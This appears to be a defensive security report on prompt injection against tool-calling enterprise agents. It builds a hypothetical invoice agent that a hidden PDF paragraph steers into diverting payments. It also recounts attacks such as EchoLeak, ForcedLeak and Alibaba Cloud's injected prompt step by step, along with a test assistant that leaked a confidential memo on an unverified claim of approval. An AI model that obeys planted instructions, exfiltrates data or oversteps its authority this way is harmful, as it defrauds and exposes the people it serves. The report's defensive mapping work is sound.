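# Security exposure from giving enterprise AI agents authority to call tools

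## How a tool-calling agent works and why outsiders can steer it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. On its own, it can draft a reply to a supplier but cannot send it. Companies therefore connect the model to software functions, called tools, that can search a database, send mail or book a payment. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools repeatedly, with little or no human input between calls. Its authority is whatever the company permits it to read, decide and do without asking a person.

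The security problem starts with what the agent reads. If an accounts department lets an agent work through its inbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the agent. Emails, attachments and web pages are untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the organisation, or someone without the agent's permissions, can write or alter. Whether such text can change what the agent does depends on how the agent works.

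### The loop, message by message

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text.

Before the first step, the company's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The context includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and a description of each tool. Each description gives the tool's name, explains in plain language what it does and when to use it, and lists the arguments it takes. The model receives this description of a payment tool, for example, but never the code behind it. Anthropic's service builds a special system prompt from these definitions and the company's own instructions, according to Anthropic's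 *Define tools*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same arrangement.

The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. The call has no effect until the company's software reads it and runs the query or sends the mail. The software then puts the result in a new message. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, this message has the role "user", the same role as a message that a person typed, and the result sits inside it in a block labelled as a tool result. The software sends the whole record back to the model, including the tool definitions, original request, tool call and result, and the model reads this longer context and chooses again. The cycle usually ends when the model answers without asking for a tool, though a length limit or a refusal can also end it.

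He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put this agent loop into notation. Write Hₜ for the context at the start of step t: the user's task, plus every earlier action and every earlier result. The model maps Hₜ to an action, which may include some text and which contains a set of tool calls Cₜ. Each call is a pair, a function and its arguments. Software executes the calls and gets back a set of results Oₜ. Then:

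Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ, followed by the action at step t and the results Oₜ

If Cₜ is empty, the loop stops.

Nothing is removed from H in this scheme, so a sentence that came in with a tool result at step 1 is still in the context at step 4, when the model chooses whether to pay. The model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to a payment on one run and a query to the supplier on the next.

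When a company uses third-party tools, the tool providers' descriptions enter the part of the agent's context that carries the instructions. Outsiders can then write into the context through tool descriptions as well as tool results. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust to planted instructions, describes tool results as the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's trust boundary, which is correct if the company wrote all its own tool descriptions.

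### An agent that pays invoices

Imagine a company that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and gives the work to an agent with six tools.

| Tool | Arguments the model fills in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Folder, date | Returns messages and the text of their attachments |
| Search purchase orders | Order number or supplier | Returns what the company ordered and at what price |
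| Read supplier record | Supplier number | Returns contacts and the bank account on file |
| Change bank details | Supplier number, new account | Overwrites the account on file |
| Schedule payment | Supplier number, amount, date | Sends money to the account on file |
| Send email | Recipient, subject, body | Sends mail from the company's address |

An ordinary invoice, for $4,200 from a packaging supplier, goes through like this:

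1. The context holds the company's instructions, the six tool descriptions and the task of processing new invoices. The model calls the mailbox tool, which returns a short email and the text of a PDF.
2. The model makes two calls at once, to the purchase order search and the supplier record. The order is for $4,200, and the account on file matches the one on the invoice.
3. The model calls the payment tool with the supplier number, the amount and the due date. A confirmation comes back.
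4. The model calls the email tool to tell the supplier when the money will arrive.
5. The model writes a one-line summary for the accounts team and asks for no tool. C₅ is empty and the loop ends.

The agent makes these five tool calls without a person involved. At 1,000 invoices a month, it makes 5,000 calls, 4,000 of them with a stranger's text already in its context.

Now suppose the PDF has one more paragraph, in white type on a white background. It is worded as a routine notice that the supplier has moved to a new bank and that the record needs updating before payment. Steps 1 and 2 go as before. At step 3, if the attack works, the model calls the tool that changes bank details and copies in the account number from the hidden paragraph. Then it schedules the payment, emails the supplier and writes its summary. The software does not malfunction. The agent has permission to change bank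 details, and the payment matches the exact amount of a genuine order. But the $4,200 goes to the attacker, and so will the next payment meant for the supplier, because the altered record stays on file.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task, so that the agent serves the attacker. The user is honest and the attacker never interacts with the agent directly, whereas in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker. The term dates from 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated the attack on products such as Bing's chatbot.

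The hidden paragraph made the agent add a call that the task did not need. He and colleagues distinguish such attacks from ones that only alter the arguments of calls the agent was already going to make, such as the amount of a payment or the text of an email. They consider altered arguments harder to defend against, because the attack uses the same tools the agent needs for its task, so taking tools away doesn't help. Removing the bank-details tool would stop the fraud above, but it would not prevent an inflated payment.

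Criminals are already sending this kind of mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice-fraud campaign with invisible instructions for email agents, which the security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The invoices were for around $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. They came with made-up reply chains and a discount about to expire, the usual lures for a human reader. The security company Barracuda has also found phishing emails that try to manipulate people and AI assistants at once, as Mascellino (2026) reported the same month in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

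Those examples are attempts. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs automated attack tools against existing open-source agent applications, tests what an agent does when it meets such a note. In one scenario, the attack was a note on an invoice handled by a banking assistant that pays bills. In one run, the assistant retrieved the invoice, selected the attacker as payee and filled in a payment method. It then held up the payment by asking the user to confirm, as its system prompt told it to, and the run ended there with no money moved. None of the twelve runs of this scenario in the main evaluation produced a payment either. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model and an old one by late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to how often a current agent would pick the wrong payee.

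### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Developers use labels to separate the system prompt, the user's request and tool results in the model's context, and they train the model to rank these sources. But the labels and the text they mark reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model relies heavily on how text sounds to identify its source.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained each probe on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that it could only pick up the effect of the label. Then they took text written by real users and labelled it as tool output. If the labels determined which role the model assigned, the probes should have given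 "tool" a high probability. Across four models, they instead gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

Attacks succeeded more often when the misreading was worse. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a secret file to an outside server, the success rate was 2% where the probe found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. Every attempt used the same command and changed only the framing around it, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the command. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work.

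Better labels would not solve the problem, because the data an agent reads is full of legitimate instructions. *RAISED* gives the example of a message telling the reader to confirm something by entering a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result could not finish that task. Invoices are harder, because processing them means following an outsider's instructions, such as "Pay within 30 days, quoting this reference." Suppliers also change banks and write to say so. The hidden paragraph in the PDF may be worded exactly like an honest notice, differing only in who wrote it and whether that person had any right to ask, and the agent cannot establish either from the text alone.

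Training helps models resist injected instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results with scepticism, and its *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put third-party content only in tool results. The same page advises them to restrict the model's access to data and actions so that a successful injection does little damage, which suggests that Anthropic does not expect training to stop every attack. The success rate of attacks varies with the model and the attacker, so a company has to measure it for its own agent.

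### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, an attack that is nearly 30 years old. The attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form field, such as the one for a surname. If the website pastes the surname straight into its query, the database runs the fragment as a command. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately, so the database engine never interprets the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

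The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar cure for agents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the cure for SQL injection worked because databases handle commands and data differently, so engineers had a distinction to enforce. A language model has no such distinction: "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, detecting attacks, training the model to favour its instructions and marking which text is data all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

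David C proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older term in computer security for a program that has more privileges than an attacker and is tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. The invoice agent fits this description closely, because it reads what suppliers send and can write to the company's table of bank accounts, which suppliers cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out before it uses a privilege. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", for which no such repair exists, so a company can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

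Zhou and colleagues recorded a case in which the attacker talked to the agent directly. An office assistant served a group chat, and a second, private agent held a management-only memo on a company takeover. An ordinary member of the group asked the assistant for the memo's figures, and it refused. A few messages later, the member claimed to have approval and pasted in a quotation from a supposed project lead, which the assistant accepted without checking. It then asked the private agent for the figures without mentioning who wanted them or that permission had been disputed, and posted the bid ceiling, the contact and the deadline to the group. Only one of twelve runs of the same scenario in the main evaluation ended in a leak. But the member, who had no access to the memo or the private agent, got the contents by using the assistant's access.

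The NCSC's argument that injection can never be fully fixed because models only predict the next token describes current models, but doesn't prove that the problem is permanent. Ye and colleagues treat it as an open question whether different training or design could let a model reliably tell where text comes from. Some system designs already enforce part of the separation between trusted and untrusted text outside the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the step that makes the plan. Still, the NCSC's argument seems right as a planning assumption. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, adopts much the same one, that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The NCSC's test for the worst an injection can do is to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, that means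 assuming that every supplier, and anyone able to pose as one, could change bank details and schedule payments.

### Fooled into saying, fooled into doing

Prompt injection is also harmful in chatbots that can only talk. The security firm Blue41 tested the AI assistant of the Dutch bank Bunq and found that an attacker could target a customer with a transfer of €0.02. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the planted text sat in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The customer would lose money only if they believed the message and acted on it.

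With an agent, that last step can disappear. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to some meeting requests. One email, supposedly from a vendor, contains invisible instructions to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the injection works, the agent forwards those messages before the user sees any drafts.

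The difference matters to anyone auditing such a system because an agent's mistake, unlike a chatbot's, may not be visible on the screen. The agent's own report is weak evidence, since it can include an action that never took place or omit one that did. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when records or the state of the application confirmed it. The invoice agent could end with the same summary, "invoice paid, $4,200", for both the honest PDF and the poisoned one. The fraud shows up in the log of tool calls as one extra line between the supplier lookup and the payment.

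## List who can reach the agent at each stage

If anyone whose text reaches the invoice agent may be able to steer it, the company needs to know who those people are and what they could make the agent do. A stage map is a table that lists, for each stage of the agent loop, who can write to that stage, what it can reach and what damage could follow. The stages are perceiving (reading input and tool results), planning (choosing the next step) and acting (calling a tool).

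The agent's developers may not know who fills in the databases it reads. They need help from whoever runs the mailbox, the purchasing system and the supplier records to list who can reach the agent.

### How to build the map

The list starts with every source the agent reads. The invoice agent reads its system prompt, the tool descriptions, the task, the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records, and the confirmations and error messages that tools return. Listing individual fields helps, because staff may fill in one field of a record and outsiders another. The test on Bunq's assistant used a field that outsiders can fill in, and Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a similar attack on a bank's assistant through payment references and uploaded PDFs.

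The next step is to list everyone who can write to each source, including people who reach it through another system. In 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, that let outsiders reach the agent this way, and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker puts instructions in the description field of a public sales enquiry form, and Salesforce stores the enquiry as a customer record. When an employee later asks the agent only to process new enquiries in the company's own database, the agent also follows the hidden instructions, looks up sensitive customer data and sends it out.

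*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of actor that make a useful checklist: the agent's developer, the operator who deploys it, its user, other agents, suppliers of models and software, and the "environment", meaning the outside content the agent reads. A company should split the environment into the groups of people who can supply that content. For the invoice agent, these include current suppliers, people posing as suppliers, and former suppliers whose logins still work.

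The third list covers every tool and the logins and keys it uses. A tool can often reach more than its description suggests. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant and attacked it. The assistant's web reader, meant for financial news, could also connect to a private server on the internal network. Its code tool, meant for drawing charts, could read credential files in a shared folder and fetch an access token for the cloud account. Unit 42 set up these weaknesses itself, so the tests show what such mistakes allow but not how common they are.

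The next step is to list every lasting effect, meaning any change that remains after the run ends. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked industry in early 2026 how to secure agents, it used a similar criterion. It limited its request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", MeriTalk reported. The invoice agent's three possible lasting effects are overwriting bank details, scheduling a payment and sending an email. Staff can restore an account number and cancel a payment before its date, but they can't take back an email that someone has read.

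The last list covers every route by which data can leave. Any tool that writes something can carry data out in its arguments. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, gives emails, documents and updates to customer records as examples in *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. An ordinary reply can also carry data out. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a test in which an attacker wrote to a customer service agent and received its entire knowledge source, about ten rows of data, by return email. The testers put the limit at about 100 rows per message.

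Tools that only read can leak data too, because the owner of a website sees which addresses a visitor opens. Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", describes how Ayush Paul used this against Claude. Anthropic had stopped Claude's web tool from opening addresses the model made up, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

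Once the lists are complete, the next step is to trace, for each outside writer, which source their text enters, which tools the agent has during that run, and which of those tools have lasting effects or send data out. The source and the tool need not be related, because text stays in the context for the rest of the run. For example, an email about packaging could lead the agent to change a cleaning firm's bank details.

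### The map for the invoice agent

The map below assumes that the company wrote its own tools, that the lookup tools can read every order and supplier record, and that suppliers update their own details through a web portal.

| Stage | Part of the agent | Who can write to it | What it can reach | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Every later step of the run | False invoices, hidden instructions |
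| Perceiving | Purchase orders | Purchasing staff | The check on the amount | A false order makes a false invoice look genuine |
| Perceiving | Supplier records | Accounts staff, the agent itself, and suppliers through the portal | The check on the bank account, and every later step | A false account passes the check, or hidden instructions enter |
| Perceiving | Confirmations and errors | The company's developers, the bank and the mail provider | Every later step | The agent pays twice, or reports a payment that failed |
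| Planning | System prompt and tool descriptions | The company's developers | Every run | The agent mishandles every invoice |
| Planning | The task | Accounts staff | One run | An employee misuses the agent's access |
| Planning | The model | The model's provider | Every run | Behaviour changes after an update |
| Planning | The context as it grows | Everyone named above | The choice of every tool call | The agent makes a call the task did not need |
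| Acting | Order and supplier lookups | Anyone whose text is in the context | All orders and supplier records | The agent gathers data for a leak |
| Acting | Change bank details | Anyone whose text is in the context | Every supplier's account on file | Later payments go to a thief, or bounce |
| Acting | Schedule payment | Anyone whose text is in the context | The company's money | Inflated, duplicate or early payments |
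| Acting | Send email | Anyone whose text is in the context | Any address | Prices and account numbers leak, or fraudulent mail goes out in the company's name |
| Acting | Summary for the accounts team | Anyone whose text is in the context | Staff who rely on it | Staff overlook a fraud |

Suppliers and strangers can write to two of these sources, the emails and the supplier records. Text from either source can influence three tools with lasting effects, so there are six paths to examine. The hidden paragraph in the PDF followed the path from an attachment to the bank-details tool.

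### The path through the supplier portal

The supplier record is the easier of the two sources to overlook. Suppose suppliers use a portal to edit their contact names, delivery notes and bank details, and a program copies the changes into the company's database every night. When the agent reads the record with a lookup tool, it is reading text from the supplier, or from someone who stole the supplier's password, even though the record looks like internal data to the agent's developers.

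That person can plant instructions in the delivery notes, perhaps aimed at another supplier's account, or enter a new account number and send an invoice that quotes it. In the second attack, the agent compares the invoice with the record, finds that they match and pays. The check doesn't catch this because the same outsider wrote both, even though the record looks like the company's own information. This attack contains no instructions, so a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would still pay.

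MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes attackers placing false information or malicious instructions where an agent's tool will later fetch them. Researchers at the security firm Zenity combined the two in an August 2024 test against the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. *AI Red Teaming* (Torkura, 2025) recounts that they sent an email containing their own bank details and a prompt injection. Copilot indexed incoming mail for later searches. When an employee asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot could retrieve the email and answer with the attacker's account. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker did not need access to any account inside the company.

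A company can find paths like this by tracing each field back to the person who first typed it. It also needs a check on bank details that doesn't depend on the agent. Experts interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommend keeping the supplier list small, confirming that each supplier is real before adding it, and looking for suppliers that share a bank account. That last check could expose an attacker who diverts several suppliers' payments to one account.

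### Two quick screening rules

A full map takes work, so it helps to identify quickly which agents need one most urgently. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposed looking for three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because an attacker can plant instructions in the content that tell the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

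The invoice agent has all three, since it can look up every supplier's prices, read email from strangers, and send email to any address. Limiting its outgoing email to addresses on file would stop a stranger from receiving the data, but a dishonest supplier could still ask for a competitor's prices and get them in a reply.

If the company removes the email tool, the agent no longer has the lethal trifecta, but the fraud in the PDF still works because it moves money and doesn't require any data to leave. An attacker could also still commit sabotage, for example by replacing account numbers with invalid ones so that payments bounce. Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft.

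Ordinary invoice fraud doesn't depend on stealing data either. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers sent fake invoices for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a business software service. They partly personalised the invoices to the recipient, placed them below a forged message from the chief executive, and requested transfers to their own accounts.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and catches these cases. It considers whether an agent can:

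- process untrustworthy input
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change state (alter anything outside itself) or communicate externally

Meta argues that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The invoice agent has all three even without its email tool, because changing bank details counts as changing state.

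Meta's rule also narrows the remedies. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices has to take in untrustworthy input, and it needs access to sensitive systems to check orders or make payments. The remaining option is to restrict what it does, for example by having it prepare payments for a person to release.

| Version of the agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
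| All six tools | All three capabilities | Needs supervision | Steal data and divert payments |
| No email tool | No way to send data out | Needs supervision | Divert payments |
| Reads mail and records, answers staff questions, changes nothing | No way to send data out | Allowed | Give a clerk a false account number |
| Pays from orders and supplier records, never opens mail | No way to send data out | Allowed only if supplier records count as trustworthy | Divert payments through the portal |

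The third version shows a weakness in Meta's rule, which Meta says doesn't cover "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. The attack in the Copilot test consisted entirely of misinformation, yet a wrong account number on the screen could cost as much as a payment the agent made itself.

In the fourth version, the verdict depends on whether the map includes the portal. A company that has forgotten the portal would trust the supplier record and let the agent run unsupervised.

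Willison calls the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, but he objected that Meta's original diagram marked any pair of properties as "safe". One such pair is untrustworthy input and the ability to change state, which he said can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, so an agent without access to them could only make inconsequential changes, as in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection in principle, but each company still has to decide which of its systems matter.

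Neither rule depends on how much damage an agent could do, so both treat an agent that can pay $50 the same as one that can pay $5 million. They also leave out how well the model resists attack, which has improved. Willison reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running as coding agents with an automatic safety check. He wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. That preference seems right for payments, where a single successful attack can be expensive and the attacker can keep trying.

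### What the published catalogues add

Once a company has a draft map, it can use published lists of attacks to look for gaps. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out its ten entries:

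- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply-chain weaknesses
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

They describe all ten as risks that early adopters have already experienced, though their announcement names an incident for only six.

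Some of these don't apply to the invoice agent, which runs no code and talks to no other agents. Others cover risks that a map of outsiders' text can miss. The entry on people's trust is a reason to give the agent's summary its own row, because staff may act on it. The entry on cascading failures is a reason to look past the first fraudulent payment, since the altered record keeps diverting money. Rogue agents are a different kind of problem because an agent can take a harmful action without any attacker, and a map that starts from outside writers won't show that risk.

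MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is more detailed and follows the course of an attack. Its July 2026 version groups techniques under 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. This adds the attacker's preparation, which the stage map leaves out. Someone planning the PDF fraud would want to know that the company uses an agent and which tools it has. Unit 42 obtained this kind of information by asking its test assistant. ATLAS also rates each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps a company decide which paths to deal with first. Its description of impact, in which business processes "can look fine" while working for the attacker, fits the invoice fraud well. Separate entries cover manipulated memory (MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*) and altered tools (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*).

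Academic taxonomies try to locate attacks within the agent's architecture. Chu divides the agent into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the surrounding software ecosystem, and governance. Chu argues that attacks with the same label can need different defences. For example, a mail connector secretly copied messages to an outsider, and a project file made GitHub's coding assistant run an attacker's code. Chu places both under one heading in OWASP's list for language models, but checking where software comes from would address the connector, while isolating the tool's output would address the project file. The comparison doesn't cover OWASP's newer list for agents, so it doesn't show that the newer list has the same fault.

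Chu's most useful addition to the stage map is the timing of an attack's effect. An attack can take effect at once, later in the same session, in a future session, or after a delay unrelated to sessions, as when someone hides a trigger in the model during training. For the invoice agent, this suggests noting when the damage would occur. A changed account number may cost nothing until the supplier's next invoice, weeks after the run that changed it.

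Chu also sorted 116 papers by layer and time. Only 9 of the 144 resulting classifications concerned slow attacks on the three outermost layers, and none of the benchmarks surveyed tested slow attacks. One person did the sorting, and the search largely excluded company advisories and conference talks, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Still, a company shouldn't assume a benchmark has tested the slow paths on its map.

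### Common mapping errors

The most common shortcut is to list only the agent's tools. Such a list shows the supplier lookup as a harmless read-only function, with no connection to the portal. A single tool can even supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

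Another error is to treat the user's request as the only input and ignore tool results. Chu calls the underlying mistake "principal trust inversion," in which agents treat what their tools return as authoritative, even though the environment should have the least authority over them. Every tool-layer attack in Chu's survey relied on this. Each tool result needs its own row on the map, listing who can write its contents, even when it comes from the company's own database.

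A map of who can reach the agent can also go out of date when nobody has changed the agent. In the ForcedLeak attack, Salesforce's software allowed the agent to send data only to approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. A map drawn while Salesforce still owned the domain would later have been wrong. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, and Salesforce fixed it by enforcing a list of trusted addresses and securing the domain again.

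Attack methods change as well. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now publishes new versions monthly. A company should therefore redraw the affected rows whenever it adds a tool, a data import or a credential, or changes the model. It should also review the whole map on a fixed schedule, because some changes, like the expired domain, happen without anyone at the company doing anything.

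## Decide what the agent may read

The perceiving rows of the stage map show who can put text in front of the agent. For each row, the company has to decide whether that text should reach the model and in what form. The text may come from incoming mail, documents, web pages or tool results. Tool results are the easiest to overlook, and they accumulate as the agent works.

### Every action brings in new text

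Even an action intended to change something outside the agent gives the model something new to read. A payment tool, for example, is meant to send money, but it also returns a confirmation or an error, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

The invoice agent makes five calls per invoice and reads the result of each, starting with the supplier's email. Its actions can also change what it reads later. A supplier may reply to an email the agent sends, and if the agent overwrites an account number today, it will read the new number next month as the account on file.

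A check on the inbox alone therefore covers one result in five. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against planted instructions, checks every result after it enters the context and before the model acts on it. It treats the company's own software as trusted and anything written outside it as untrusted, including database records and saved notes, even when a legitimate tool fetched it.

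### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if they hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

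Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats and adding the relevant passages to its context. The attack used this search as its way in:

1. The attacker sent an email with no malware in it. Microsoft had a classifier to keep injections away from the model, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
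2. The email was long, with sections on subjects that staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Each section repeated the instructions, which made it more likely that Copilot's search would pick one up.
3. The employee asked about one of those subjects. Copilot put a piece of the email into the same context as the company's internal material.
4. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.
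5. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual notation for a link. The attacker had asked for a different one.
6. The address was that of an image, and browsers load images without a click. Copilot's page accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it received. The request reached the attacker's server with the data inside it.

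The email also asked the recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Willison (2025) had already seen similar leaks through link addresses in a dozen products, so the method was less unusual than the publicity suggested.

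The classifier, the link filter and the list of approved domains all failed, but those failures mattered only because step 3 put a stranger's text and the company's secrets in the same context. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and add outside ones only when the user asks. They based their argument on public accounts and ran no experiments. Copilot's customers could not have made this change themselves, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the leak.

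A company that builds its own agent can choose how much the agent reads at once. The invoice agent's mailbox tool can return one message per run instead of a whole day's messages, so that the agent doesn't read one supplier's text alongside every other supplier's prices.

### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from a genuine source

The EchoLeak email came from a stranger, but instructions to an agent can also come from a company its user pays. In December 2026, a developer found instructions for his agent in replies from his cloud provider.

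The case is in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, was managing his cloud services through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program that takes typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, calls to the compute, database, billing and identity services began to fail. Some of them returned 7,153 bytes of English text in place of the usual answer. The text presented itself as a technical requirement and asked the agent to send back:

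- the computer's login name, the developer's email address for code changes, and the public network address
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, its instructions, its limits and its tools

His queries needed none of this, and he sent none of it.

To check whether someone had tampered with the tool or the connection, he then repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, the cryptographic proof of who runs it. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and nothing on his computer could have rewritten the traffic. The text came back only when a request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. Small changes to that string produced ordinary errors.

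Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said the prompt was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that a user's rapid calls through an agent had triggered it. It said it would use the details only for security, and promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

Alibaba Cloud has not said whether any agent sent data back. It blamed a high rate of calls, but the developer got the prompt from a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account, but this is unconfirmed. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, and it is unclear how many customers received the prompt or whether the company has removed it everywhere. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, recent versions of the tool detect when an AI agent is running them and switch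 to an "AI Mode" with its own request identifier. The provider could use this identifier to single out agents, but there is no evidence that it triggered the prompt.

Whatever the motive, the text passed every authenticity check. The certificate correctly showed that it came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that the customer's agent should follow the instructions in it. A provider has its own interests, an employee may have others, and an intruder in the provider's systems would have the same valid certificate.

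The invoice agent reads several sources of this kind. The bank's confirmations are genuine, and so is an email from a supplier's real domain, in the sense that it comes from that domain even if a thief sent it using the supplier's password. The company can let the agent use these sources for facts that a task requires, such as whether a payment went through, but not accept tasks from them. Error messages are a good place to start. The software around the payment tool can translate each reply from the bank into one of a few codes, such as "paid", "insufficient funds" or "unknown account", and keep the original text in a log for the developers. An agent that received only "request refused" from its cloud provider would not have seen the other 7,000 bytes of the reply.

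### Which results carry the most risk

If the company can't check every tool result equally well, it helps to know where attacks succeed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on which tool result contains the planted text. The experiment ran an agent on GPT-4o mini through 20 invented office scenarios, four each on calendars, email, files, access rights and deleting data. Each task required three tools in order. Rashidi added the attacker's instruction to the result of the first, second or third tool, and counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a later tool call.

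| Position of the planted text | Runs in which the agent reached it | Runs in which it obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second tool result | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third tool result | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. For the second result, that is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. The rate fell from 60% to 20% mostly because the agent reached the text less often. It often had its answer after one call and stopped, so it never read the later text. A bug also kept some planted texts from reaching the agent, and the paper counts those runs as having stopped early. The agent may also have become harder to sway as it went on, since it obeyed in 67%, then 57%, then 29% of the runs where it saw the text, but seven runs are too few to tell.

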